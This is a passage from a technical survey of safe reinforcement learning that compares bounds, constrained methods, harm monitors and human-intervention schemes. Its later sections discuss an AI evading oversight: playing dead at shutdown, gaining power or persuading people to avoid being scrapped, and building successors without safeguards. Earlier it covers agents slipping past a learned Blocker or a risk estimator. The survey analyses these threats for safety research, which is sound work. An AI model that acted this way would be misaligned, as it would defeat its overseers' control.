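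Another remedy keeps the comparison of outcomes but gives bad ones more weight. Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that most work on constrained reinforcement learning states both goals and constraints as expected rewards, which neglects rare but possibly catastrophic outcomes. They replace the expectation with optimized certainty equivalents, a family of measures that includes the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. By that average, a baseline that is certain to yield 0.5 scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0. Nobody has worked out S-dangerousness for such measures, and it would no longer be a simple expected sum of the errors of single actions.

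Kosoy's definition reproduces the user's preferences as long as the utilities are right, so the gamble does not reveal an error in it. But people find it hard to say whether they value an ordinary day at 0.99 or 0.999 on a scale whose bottom is a catastrophe, and the permitted risk differs by a factor of about ten between the two. Designers who cannot get this utility reliably have good reason to add an explicit limit on the probability of catastrophe.

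### Does safety bring competence with it?

The third reduction of Plaut and colleagues turns a bound R on catastrophe regret into a bound of (T + 1)R on regret in total reward. The first bound has to cover a very broad class of payoff functions, including the reward itself, so "catastrophe" loses its usual meaning. This is why the reduction appears to derive competence from safety, even though the copier can be perfectly safe and incompetent.

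A delivery robot that stands still to avoid falling down the stairs does perfectly if the payoff is the chance of not falling. But if the payoff is the reward for delivering parcels, it does badly while the mentor does well. The robot is safe in the ordinary sense, but it lacks the guarantee that the theorem assumes.

An agent with that guarantee has to do nearly as well as its mentor by every standard that satisfies local generalization. Because it never observes a payoff, it cannot find out which standard applies, and the only way to do well by all of them is to imitate the mentor closely. The agent will therefore be competent if its mentor is.

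The guarantee also limits how well the agent can perform. Plaut and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from applying their theorem to the reversed reward 1 − r, which satisfies local generalization whenever r does. The theorem then implies that the agent's total reward exceeds the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. With R = 0.01, the agent's average reward stays within about 0.01 of the mentor's, so if the mentor earns 0.5 where 0.9 is possible, the agent also earns about 0.5. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for an agent of the kind Kosoy studied, which can learn to outperform a mediocre mentor.

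The guarantee does, however, imply a dangerousness bound with the mentor as the baseline, though Plaut and colleagues do not draw this consequence either. Let S be a fixed time. For each step before S, we define the payoff of an action as the total reward the agent can expect from that step on if it takes the action, then follows the mentor until S and acts optimally afterwards, divided by T. From S onwards, we set the payoff to 1. These payoffs are valid because they lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy local generalization if the rewards and transition probabilities do, since a small change in where the agent goes next can change the expected future reward only slightly. By the same cancellation as in the sum of Bellman errors, the agent's catastrophe regret for these payoffs equals its S-dangerousness divided by T. So if R = 0.01, the agent's S-dangerousness is at most 0.01 per step of the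 run, for any choice of S.

Ordinary regret relative to the mentor did not have this consequence, as the agent with the 0.55 cap showed. The catastrophe guarantee differs because it covers all admissible payoffs, including the chance of keeping later earnings uncapped. The cap reduces that chance from 1 to 0 in a single step, so the regret is 1.

### Four agents compared

We can compare the criteria by applying them to four agents in the same world. A run lasts one unit of time. The baseline earns 0.5 and never causes a catastrophe. A safe method, which the mentor can demonstrate, earns 0.9, the optimum. A catastrophe reduces all later earnings to zero.

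The baseline copier follows the baseline. The gambler starts with an untried action that has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise earns 1. The cautious learner follows the baseline for the first tenth of the run while it learns the safe method from the mentor, then switches to that method. When it switches, it has a 1 per cent chance of taking an untried action by mistake and causing a catastrophe. The reckless learner experiments immediately, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and uses the safe method if it survives.

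The gambler has less regret than the copier, whose regret is close to the reckless learner's. With a bound of 0.01, comparing learners directly with the baseline rules out only the reckless learner, while a bound that covers every time for S also rules out the gambler. Without the safe method, the optimum would be 0.6, the gambler would have no regret, and only the last two columns would count against it.

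| Agent | Expected utility | Regret | Dangerousness if S never happens | Highest dangerousness for any time of S | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of an unprecedented action without the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline copier | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambler | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 40% | 100% |
| Cautious learner | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.008 | 1% | 1% |
| Reckless learner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 50% | 100% |

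## Whether the agent must be told what counts as a catastrophe

The comparison of the four agents assumed that everyone knew which outcome was the catastrophe. Researchers disagree about where a real agent should get this knowledge. Most of the agents described so far infer what to avoid from a mentor's behaviour. Many other researchers would have the designers state it explicitly, either as a limit on some measure of harm or as a safety specification, which describes the outcomes the agent must not cause.

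### What a specification tells the agent

There are good reasons to state the harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) argues that a separate safety limit prevents an agent from increasing its reward at the expense of safety. If a crash only subtracts 100 points from a courier robot's reward, the robot will accept a crash that lets it earn 150. Engineers and regulators can also read a written limit before anyone switches the robot on, which they cannot do with a mentor's habits. A specification can also distinguish the first cure for a disease from the first release of a pathogen, while a pessimistic agent treats both as unprecedented events.

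The main argument for relying on a trusted policy instead is that no list of harms will be complete. A careful van driver avoids blocking ambulances or waking a whole street at night, even though no employer has written these rules down. An agent that does only what the driver might do also avoids these harms, without being told what they are.

The driver's behaviour also contains information that a specification usually lacks. Suppose the designers tell the agent in the two-world example that s₂ is a catastrophe. The agent still does not know whether action a or action b leads there, so it can do no better than before. A mentor who takes action a shows the agent a safe action without mentioning s₂.

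An agent that knows which states are harmful can sometimes learn from experience which actions lead to them. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, as a robot's sensors might show it a staircase. It counts where each action has taken it and uses these counts to estimate each action's risk and how confident it can be in the estimate. Suppose it starts with one imaginary observation of an action ending safely and one of it ending badly, and then sees eight safe results. The expected risk is 10 per cent, but the paper's inequality gives 90 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 37 per cent. After 98 safe results, the expected risk is 1 per cent and the bound is 4 per cent. However, the agent had to take the action 98 times to learn this, and its risk estimate for the first attempt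 came entirely from the imaginary observations.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual way to state a harm mathematically is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This is an MDP in which each step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the designers set a budget d. The agent has to find a policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

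The cap applies to expected cost, so a budget of 1 permits both a policy that always incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and one with a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 100. Discounting also gives late harms little weight, as it did with regret. Designers can avoid both problems by giving a catastrophe a cost of 1, ending the run when it happens and not discounting costs. The expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe.

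Many algorithms for CMDPs aim to satisfy the cap only by the end of training. To stay within it throughout training, the agent normally has to know the cost function or observe the costs, whereas the agent that Plaut and colleagues study never observes a payoff. It also needs a safe policy to start from, and most of the theory assumes it can restart after each episode.

### Exploring while a safe retreat remains

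Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, combines these ingredients. It starts with a baseline policy the designers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The baseline may perform poorly, but it must stay within the cap in every model of the world consistent with what the designers know at the start.

Before each action, the agent calculates

Φ = (cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t),

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the baseline afterwards. If Φ is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the baseline. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already incurred 6, and it estimates the discounted remaining cost after some action at 3. The total is 9, so it goes ahead. If its next proposal would bring the total to 11, it hands over to the baseline. It can still do so within the budget, because the estimate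 it accepted a step earlier already included the cost of following the baseline from there.

Under Theorem 1, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the noise isGaussian, the dynamics are smooth with known limits on how fast they can change, and the agent's model has reliable error bars. The main proof also assumes that the agent knows the cost function, but Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension to costs the agent has to learn.

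The pessimism in the theorem is severe. Q includes a surcharge for the model's uncertainty, with a weight of

C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β / σ,

where C̄ is a limit on the size of costs, n is the number of state dimensions, β sets the width of the error bars and σ is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 2,970. If the uncertainty is the same at every step, it has to be below about 3 parts in a million, some 30,000 times smaller than the noise, for the surcharge over a whole run to stay below 1. With a budget of 1 and a less accurate model, the agent would begin every run by following its baseline.

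To improve on the baseline, SOOPER tries out policies inside its learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the real agent would have handed over to the baseline, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the baseline would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over if it can earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain places encourages it to gather the data that will later let it do more. Theorem 2 bounds the total regret over N episodes by a quantity of order

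Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from N log N observations. This is sublinear if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires quite smooth dynamics.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the baseline had trained on. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any competing algorithm that stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues then ran it on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car satisfied the constraint throughout and eventually earned roughly twice the baseline's reward.

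These results are impressive for a method with a safety proof, but the constraint limits the average cost, which Wendl and colleagues usually measured over 128 trajectories in the simulations. A single trajectory could therefore exceed the budget. The budget also applies to each episode separately, so the risks add up. If d stands for a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the designers would have to reduce it to one in 100,000 to keep the total risk over 1,000 episodes near 1 per cent. Wendl and colleagues list as open problems learning without resets and constraints that hold with high probability in particular states.

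### Harm compared with the alternative

Designers may not know what cost to assign to an outcome, but they may be able to say what would have happened otherwise. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm in this way. Let Y(a) be the outcome for a person if the agent takes action a, and let a′ be a reference action, such as giving the standard medication. The action harms the person if Y(a) < Y(a′), even if a is better on average. The harm rate among people in state x is

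HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x ).

S-dangerousness compares expected utilities, so it can be negative for a treatment that harms many people if others gain more. Li and colleagues give an example with four patients and two rounds of treatment. Surgery in both rounds has the best total outcome, 30, but it leaves patients worse off than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only in the first round lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate.

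Their agent subtracts β times the harm rate from each outcome and learns from recorded data to maximise what remains. The difficulty is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, so the designers have to assume a correlation ρ between them. Under the standard assumption about the shape of the distribution, the harm rate is

Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / √(σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′) ),

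where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution, r is the average outcome and the σs are standard deviations. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then 36 per cent if ρ = 0, 13 per cent if ρ = 0.9 and zero if ρ = 1. The data cannot show which is right, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

Their Theorem 2 bounds the difference in total discounted harm between the learned policy and the policy that is optimal for the penalised outcome by

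(2 / (1 − γ)) · (C + 1) · ((1 − γ)R)^(α/(α+1)).

R is a bound on the agent's regret, and C and α describe how clearly the best action stands out from the others. With α = 1, reducing R a hundredfold reduces the theorem's bound tenfold. But the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy harms about as many people as the optimal policy, which may itself harm many people if β is small.

In a test on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8 per cent. The harm-aware policies had outcomes between 4.90 and 5.70 and harm rates between 6.5 and 13 per cent. Li and colleagues report the same 26.8 per cent for all three values of ρ, although the formula would normally give different rates, so we can learn little from their table about how much the measured harm depends on the assumed value of ρ.

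The definition also compares only the outcomes of the current step, so an action that looks good now but ruins the patient's later options does not count as harm. Kosoy introduced the event S to catch this kind of damage.

### A cautious check before every action

Both of these approaches build safety into how the agent learns. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a separate program instead estimates the risk of each action while the agent runs, and blocks those that are too risky. The agent can be any system.

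Each of the program's hypotheses about the world gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom, unknown to the others, is right. Taking the average of their estimates would ignore a correct expert in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is always safe, but a single implausible expert could then block every action. The program therefore takes the highest estimate among the hypotheses that remain plausible. To find these, it ranks all hypotheses by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it.

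Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and put the risk of an action at 0.1, 2 and 60 per cent respectively. The average risk is about 1.5 per cent, so a program that blocks actions with an average risk above 5 per cent would allow this one. A program that applies the same limit to each plausible hypothesis separately would block the action with α = 0.01, because the third hypothesis counts as plausible, but would allow it with α = 0.05, because that hypothesis is dropped.

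The main result, Proposition 4.5, applies when α < δw, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In that case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. The proof uses the same fact about martingales as Cohen and Hutter's theorem. This fact implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis always stays above α. The combined probability in the test cannot exceed 1, so the program then never drops the true hypothesis.

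Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In that case, the program only needs the hypothesis with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the risk estimated by that hypothesis is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem does not establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because its actions influence them.

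Proposition 4.5 shows what an agent gains from knowing what harm is. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, α has to be just below one in 10,000. With the same values, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had to consider hypotheses with a probability of only one in 10 billion, about a million times smaller, because it was guarding against an event that nobody had specified. But part of this advantage may disappear, because the true hypothesis must now be right about the meaning of "harm" as well as about the world. If the correct interpretation starts with only a thousandth of the weight, α has to be below one in 10 million.

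It is not quite clear how the program would learn that meaning. Bengio and colleagues say that developers need not write down a safety constraint if some process generates data about harm, but they leave the design of that process to future work. Elsewhere they assume that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the hypotheses cover the different ways of interpreting the specification. The second assumption is more realistic for catastrophes, since one can hardly collect examples of them.

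Data about harm may also be wrong. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs and another when the monitoring system records it. While the monitor works, the two fit the data equally well, so a cautious program keeps both. If interference with the monitor also counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the program can block the first attempt to interfere.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small gambling problem. The player has 25 turns on ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout depends on how many of them appear on a hidden list. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the machines with the highest average payouts are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a check with α close to 0 blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close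 to 1. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so the proposition gives no assurance here unless α is below 1/1,024. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below about one in 100,000. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is so small that the player hardly plays. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might remedy it.

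The check also limits the risk of each action separately, so an agent that acts many times needs a much stricter threshold. In practice, a neural network would estimate the risk, and the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates, which is another open problem.

### Learning when a person would intervene

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) relied on a person's judgment of what was catastrophic instead of a written specification. The person watched an agent learning to play a video game, blocked any action that seemed catastrophic, and substituted a safe one. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over the supervision permanently.

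Saunders and colleagues declared an outcome catastrophic in each game. In *Pong* it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was shooting one's own barriers. The agents learned both games without a catastrophe. The *Pong* Blocker even stopped an agent that had been trained to seek the forbidden zone.

An agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no Blocker never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this was because it kept forgetting the penalty. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between about one in a billion and 30 per cent. This supports the view that a safety limit should be separate from the reward.

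*Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, was harder. An agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. Presumably the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among 20,000 training labels, which reduced the death rate twentyfold, to one per 10,000 frames. The rate without any supervision was one per 200. Even the reduced rate would mean about 100 deaths in a million frames.

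The amount of human work depends on how rare the catastrophes are. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would have contained an attempted catastrophe, and the same training would have taken 110 days. They expected that supervising an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, would take at least a year. Supervising a safer agent therefore takes more time, because the person waits longer for each action that needs blocking.

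Later researchers tried to reduce this burden. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) adds a learned model of the world, so that the agent needs less experience and therefore less supervision. Saunders and colleagues had recommended this, noting that chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. SOOPER goes further and tries risky behaviour only in its model. Saunders and colleagues had also suggested that the person could take a break while the agent was in familiar situations, as long as the program that decided when to call them back never missed a new danger. Plaut and colleagues later proved what such a program can achieve if local generalization holds. In their one-dimensional example, the mentor answers about 100,000 queries in a million steps. At 0.8 seconds per query, this takes 22 hours, while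 watching every step would take more than nine days.

### What each approach demands of people

| Approach | What people have to do | What happens if they get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Define a cost and a budget, and supply a baseline that stays within it | The agent ignores any harm that has no cost |
| Counterfactual harm (Li and colleagues) | Choose an outcome measure and a reference action, and assume a correlation | The agent underestimates how many people it harms |
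| Bayesian oracle (Bengio and colleagues) | Describe harm or provide data about it, and supply hypotheses that include the truth | The program may allow a harmful action |
| Human intervention (Saunders and colleagues) | Recognise every dangerous action in time to stop it | The Blocker learns to allow similar actions |
| Mentor-based agents (Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, Plaut and colleagues) | Act safely when the agent asks | The agent may repeat the mentor's mistake |

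Recognising a dangerous action can be easier than performing the task well. The people who watched the games did not need to be good players, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that one can avoid at the last moment. In other cases, such as losing a point in *Pong*, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and only someone who understands the game could have blocked it. The person watching also has to act before the agent does, which rules out tasks too fast for human reactions.

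A mentor can act safely without knowing why the actions are safe. A cook who always boils kidney beans protects the guests even if the cook doesn't know that raw beans are poisonous, and so does an agent that copies the cook. Someone specifying what counts as a catastrophe would have to know about the poison, or at least think to measure whether guests fall ill. But a mentor can't help with a task that nobody can yet perform safely. People can specify that an operation must not kill the patient long before any surgeon can perform it, and in such cases a specification may be the only guidance available.

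The requirements for the mentor also vary. Kosoy requires a sane mentor, who must never enter a trap, while Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect one.

Combining a specification with a trusted policy does not automatically provide the advantages of both. SOOPER has a baseline as well as a cost, but it departs from the baseline whenever the cost allows. Suppose the designers assign a cost to hitting tyres, and the baseline also keeps the car off a flower bed. If the shortest route to the goal crosses the flower bed, SOOPER will learn to drive over it, because the specification assigns no cost to damaging the flowers.

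## What a low bound does not guarantee

A bound covers only what its definition measures. An agent can fully satisfy one of these bounds and still be useless, or stand by during a disaster it could have prevented. The researchers who proposed the bounds know about most of these limits and have good answers to several.

### An agent that never does anything

The easiest way to keep S-dangerousness at zero is to follow the baseline forever. Similarly, an agent with a mentor can ask for help at every step. It then always does what the mentor would do, so it has no regret in the survival model of Plaut and colleagues. They rule this out by requiring the number of queries to be sublinear as well. In their later paper, they keep regret and queries as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A hospital, for example, would have to decide how many minutes of a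 surgeon's time to use to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to a patient.

The Golden Handcuffs agent can also satisfy its safety corollary by leaving every action to its mentors, and at first it does. Taking any action is a simple event, so the corollary applies to it. If the imagined penalty L is a million times the minimum for this event, mentors choose at least the first 6,000 or so actions. The corollary alone would allow this to continue forever, and only the separate regret theorem shows that the agent eventually acts on its own. Cohen and Hutter likewise need a second theorem, which shows that their agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, to argue that pessimism does not make the agent useless.

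Kosoy replies that her bound is meant to separate safety from competence. This would let designers use poorly understood heuristics safely, behind a trusted checker, before anyone has found the second guarantee that covers competence.

Another argument for the separation is that users usually notice incompetence. If a scheduling assistant does nothing, its user notices within a day and replaces it, so little is lost. Nobody can wait for an irreparable loss and then correct it, so it makes sense to prove safety and test competence. The exception is an agent whose job is to prevent harm, because its incompetence can go unnoticed until the harm occurs, just as a broken smoke detector looks like a working one until there is a fire.

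### A baseline or mentor that does harm

Because the bounds are relative, an agent that meets them can still do about as much harm as its reference. If the reference has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent can have the same chance even under a very low dangerousness bound.

This is defensible if the baseline is what would happen anyway, since the user then faces the 20 per cent risk with or without the agent. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle uses such a baseline, comparing the AI with the user acting alone. But when a machine takes over a task, its designers often have to invent a baseline. Doing nothing is safe for a program that answers questions but not for one that is steering a lorry, so the lorry program's designers have to find some other simple way of driving and show that it is safe before the bound is useful.

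Kosoy wanted to formalise the requirement that running the AI should not make things worse than leaving it off. A low bound does not guarantee this, because her formula compares two policies for an AI that is switched on in both cases. Suppose a hospital dismisses its night nurse as soon as it installs a monitoring system. The nurse is gone whether the system follows its baseline or its learned policy, so the harm from her absence cancels out of the comparison. To count that harm, the designers would have to compare the hospital with one that never installed the system.

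The guarantees that depend on asking for help become trivial if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues reply that their bounds include rates, so designers can still calculate how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step will probably get through 10,000 steps without one, but has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million. Designers who know the mentor's error rate can therefore decide when to stop.

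However, the agent can't help them discover that rate. It never observes payoffs, so it can't notice that its mentor takes risks, even after a near miss. Plaut and colleagues would like future agents to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. Their present model doesn't allow this.

### Taking over in situations the agent created

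A mentor that is safe when acting alone may not be safe when it takes over from an agent halfway through. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing the bad event, even though each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. They say researchers still need to study how feasible this requirement is.

Suppose a lorry driver always takes the valley road, where the chance of a crash is 1 per cent. The agent instead takes a mountain pass, where even the driver would crash half the time. The survival model calculates the agent's and the driver's chances of crashing in the situations that the agent meets. If the agent crashes 51 per cent of the time on the pass, its regret is therefore only 0.01, although the risk has risen from 1 to 51 per cent.

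Plaut and colleagues' later theorem closes this gap because it compares the agent with a mentor on a separate run. It requires low catastrophe regret for every admissible payoff function, including one that measures the chance of staying in the valley. If that regret is at most 0.01 and the mentor would never be on the pass, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of being there at any given moment. The theorem is a strong reply, but it relies on local generalization, and there is no comparable theorem for the pessimistic agents.

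S-dangerousness does not measure how hard it would be for a person to take over either, because the definition puts an optimal policy in charge once S happens. An agent might fly a plane so low that only a perfect pilot could take over safely. If the optimal policy could do so, the low flying adds nothing to the agent's S-dangerousness, but an ordinary pilot who took over would crash. Designers who expect people to take over should replace the optimal policy in the formula with one that those people could carry out.

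The best argument for the Golden Handcuffs agent is that it gives up control early. If a short program can recognise the catastrophic event, the agent yields to a mentor as soon as the event first happens. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. That is enough for an agent that trades shares, but shutting down an agent that is driving a lorry on a mountain pass is itself dangerous.

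### Disasters from outside

An agent that is no worse than its baseline may still fail to prevent a disaster if the baseline would fail too. If an epidemic is spreading and the baseline ignores it, an agent that also ignores it has zero S-dangerousness. Low regret relative to the optimal policy rules out such inaction when the disaster is preventable and would greatly reduce value. But Kosoy's DRL bound requires a mentor whose actions never lose long-run value. If a catastrophe may strike at any moment, any delay loses long-run value, so the bound applies only if the mentor is already responding optimally.

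Kosoy wanted the theory to cover threats that the mentor cannot handle alone, such as somebody else building a hostile AI. In 2017, she therefore divided the uncorrupted states of the world into dangerous states, in which a catastrophe is impending, and safe states, in which someone has averted it.

At each step in a dangerous state, the catastrophe may occur with probability up to δ. The mentor may also make a harmful mistake with probability up to δ. Apart from these rare events, the mentor's actions must preserve long-run value and avoid corruption, and the mentor must take the best action with probability above ε. Once the world is safe, the mentor must not make any harmful mistakes.

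Kosoy gives an example that works like a lock with a code of n binary digits. Each step either enters a digit or deletes the last one. Once all n digits are entered, pressing another digit confirms the code. Confirming the right code ends the danger for good, while confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. Each entry or deletion also carries a risk of δ. The mentor doesn't know the code and tries digits at random, but can recognise the right code once it is fully entered, and then confirms it with probability ε. The mentor confirms a wrong code only with probability δ. The agent has a fixed list of possible codes but doesn't know which is right. Kosoy suggests thinking of the code as a plan of action that the mentor may or may not approve.

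In this example, δ is 1/n⁵, or about 1 in 24 million for a code of 30 digits. A mentor working alone needs on the order of a billion steps to try all the possible codes. The risks over that time add up to about 44, so disaster is almost certain. An agent with only ten candidates can find the code much more safely with the mentor's help, by entering each candidate and asking the mentor what to do. If ε is 0.1, the chance that the mentor fails to confirm the right code 66 times in a row is only 0.1 per cent. Asking 66 times about each of the ten codes takes about 2,000 steps, including the typing, and carries a total risk of disaster of about 1 in 10,000.

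Kosoy's theorem extends this to any finite list of worlds that meet her conditions. For the proof, she gives the agent two versions of every hypothesis. In the first, reaching a safe state brings the maximum reward forever, so an agent with low regret must escape danger quickly. In the second, the rewards in safe states are proportional to the real ones. The agent cannot tell the versions apart while the danger lasts, so it must escape just as quickly in both.

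The earlier DRL theorem gives a regret ρ of order (m(1 − γ))^(1/4) for these hypotheses, where m is the average number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety. A regret of ρ allows the agent to spend about ρ/(1 − γ) extra steps in danger. Each extra step carries a risk of order δ, so in the cases that matter most the final regret is of order

δρ/(1 − γ) = δ · m^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4).

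In the example, m is about n and Kosoy sets 1 − γ to 1/n⁶, so the bound is of order n^(−1/4). As the code gets longer, the agent's chance of catastrophe goes to 0, while the mentor's alone goes to 1. But the bound shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 43 per cent for a code of 30 digits and reaches 10 per cent only at 10,000 digits. The 30-digit figure is so high because the bound allows for some 10 million steps in danger, whereas the simple strategy above needs 2,000.

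The original DRL agent could treat a mentor's rare slip as permission to repeat it. Kosoy now builds the agent from idealised hypotheses in which the mentor never slips, then adds a term to the bound to account for the difference. Rare slips therefore no longer count as permission in dangerous states, though they still do in safe ones.

Kosoy keeps her earlier assumptions about the finite list of hypotheses and about rewards in uncorrupted situations. The bound is useful only if the best policy can reach safety long before the catastrophe is likely. The mentor must also recognise a good response often enough to choose it with probability above ε. This is plausible when solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with the code. It is much less plausible for a new vaccine, because a mentor may be unable to tell a good design from a harmful one, or may be argued out of a correct judgment.

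### Successors without the safeguard

Kosoy allows that an agent might make the world safe by creating other agents and destroying itself. The conditions on the mentor in safe states then hold trivially, because nothing the original agent or the mentor does has any effect anymore. This is acceptable if the new agents are good, but an agent might also create bad ones.

Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their Golden Handcuffs agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes control of the original may then be unable to stop the successor. They list mechanisms to prevent unsafe successors among the important directions for future work.

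Ebtekar and Cohen also explain how a related safeguard can go wrong. Suppose designers program an AI to act as if its shutdown button did nothing. It then has no reason to spend resources protecting the button. But if it learns that its operators would scrap an AI whose button failed, it may play dead when somebody presses it. Because playing dead could lower its rewards, it may try to remove the threat by persuading people or gaining power. The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly plans as if no mentor would ever take over. They expect it to be more robust because the trigger for a mentor takeover is inside the agent, but this gives the agent no reason to put the same trigger into the programs it writes.

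The safety corollary helps if a short program can recognise the launch of an unguarded successor from the agent's actions and observations, and if no mentor has launched one before. This could work for an agent that has never run any software. If the agent writes and launches programs all day, the recognising program would have to tell a dangerous optimiser from ordinary code, so it is probably far from short.

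Kosoy does not discuss whether S-dangerousness would count an unsafe successor as a loss, but her definition suggests that it generally would. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per unit of time and an optimal policy could earn 0.9. The agent matches the baseline until just before the halfway point, then launches a program that seizes control and reduces all later earnings to zero. If S happens at the halfway point, the baseline followed by the optimal policy earns a total of 0.70, while the agent's total stays at 0.25, so the dangerousness is 0.45. The sum of Bellman errors assigns this whole loss to the action of launching the program, even if the damage comes much later. A certificate for that action would have to cover everything the program might do.

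This assumes that the utility includes what happens after the original agent stops running. If the utility consists only of rewards the agent receives, any damage done after the designers switch the agent off is not counted. It also assumes that the user recognises the danger. A user who believes the program is a harmless backup expects no loss from launching it.

The optimal policy that takes over at S might also be able to stop a successor that no real person could stop. If so, the dangerousness is close to zero when S happens halfway through the run. The problem still shows up in the bound, because the bound has to hold for every S, including one that never happens. If S never happens, the optimal policy never takes over, and the baseline earns 0.50 over the whole run while the agent earns 0.25, so the dangerousness is 0.25.

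### A thousand copies of the same agent

A risk that is acceptable for one agent may be unacceptable for many. If each of 1,000 independent runs has a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

But copies of the same program are unlikely to fail independently. They have the same prior and may have the same mentor, so a mistake in either affects them all. The table shows what happens if part of each copy's 0.1 per cent risk comes from a shared error that makes every copy fail, and the rest is independent.

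| Part of the risk due to a shared error | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that all 1,000 copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | practically zero |
| Half | 39% | 0.05% |
| Nine tenths | 10% | 0.09% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The expected number of catastrophes is about one in every row. If a single catastrophe would ruin everything, as the release of a pathogen might, shared errors are better because they make it less likely that any copy fails. If each catastrophe is local, such as a crash or a failed operation, shared errors can be worse because they leave no working copies to take over.

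Copies of an agent may fail nearly independently when the cause is bad luck in what each one observes, but if the true world is missing from the hypotheses, it is missing for every copy. Suppose designers are 99 per cent sure that a theorem's assumptions hold, and the theorem then limits the risk to 0.1 per cent per run. If the assumptions are wrong, the theorem sets no limit, so the overall risk for each copy could be as high as 1.1 per cent, mostly from an error that the copies share. Tightening the theorem's bound to one in a million would reduce this only to about 1 per cent.

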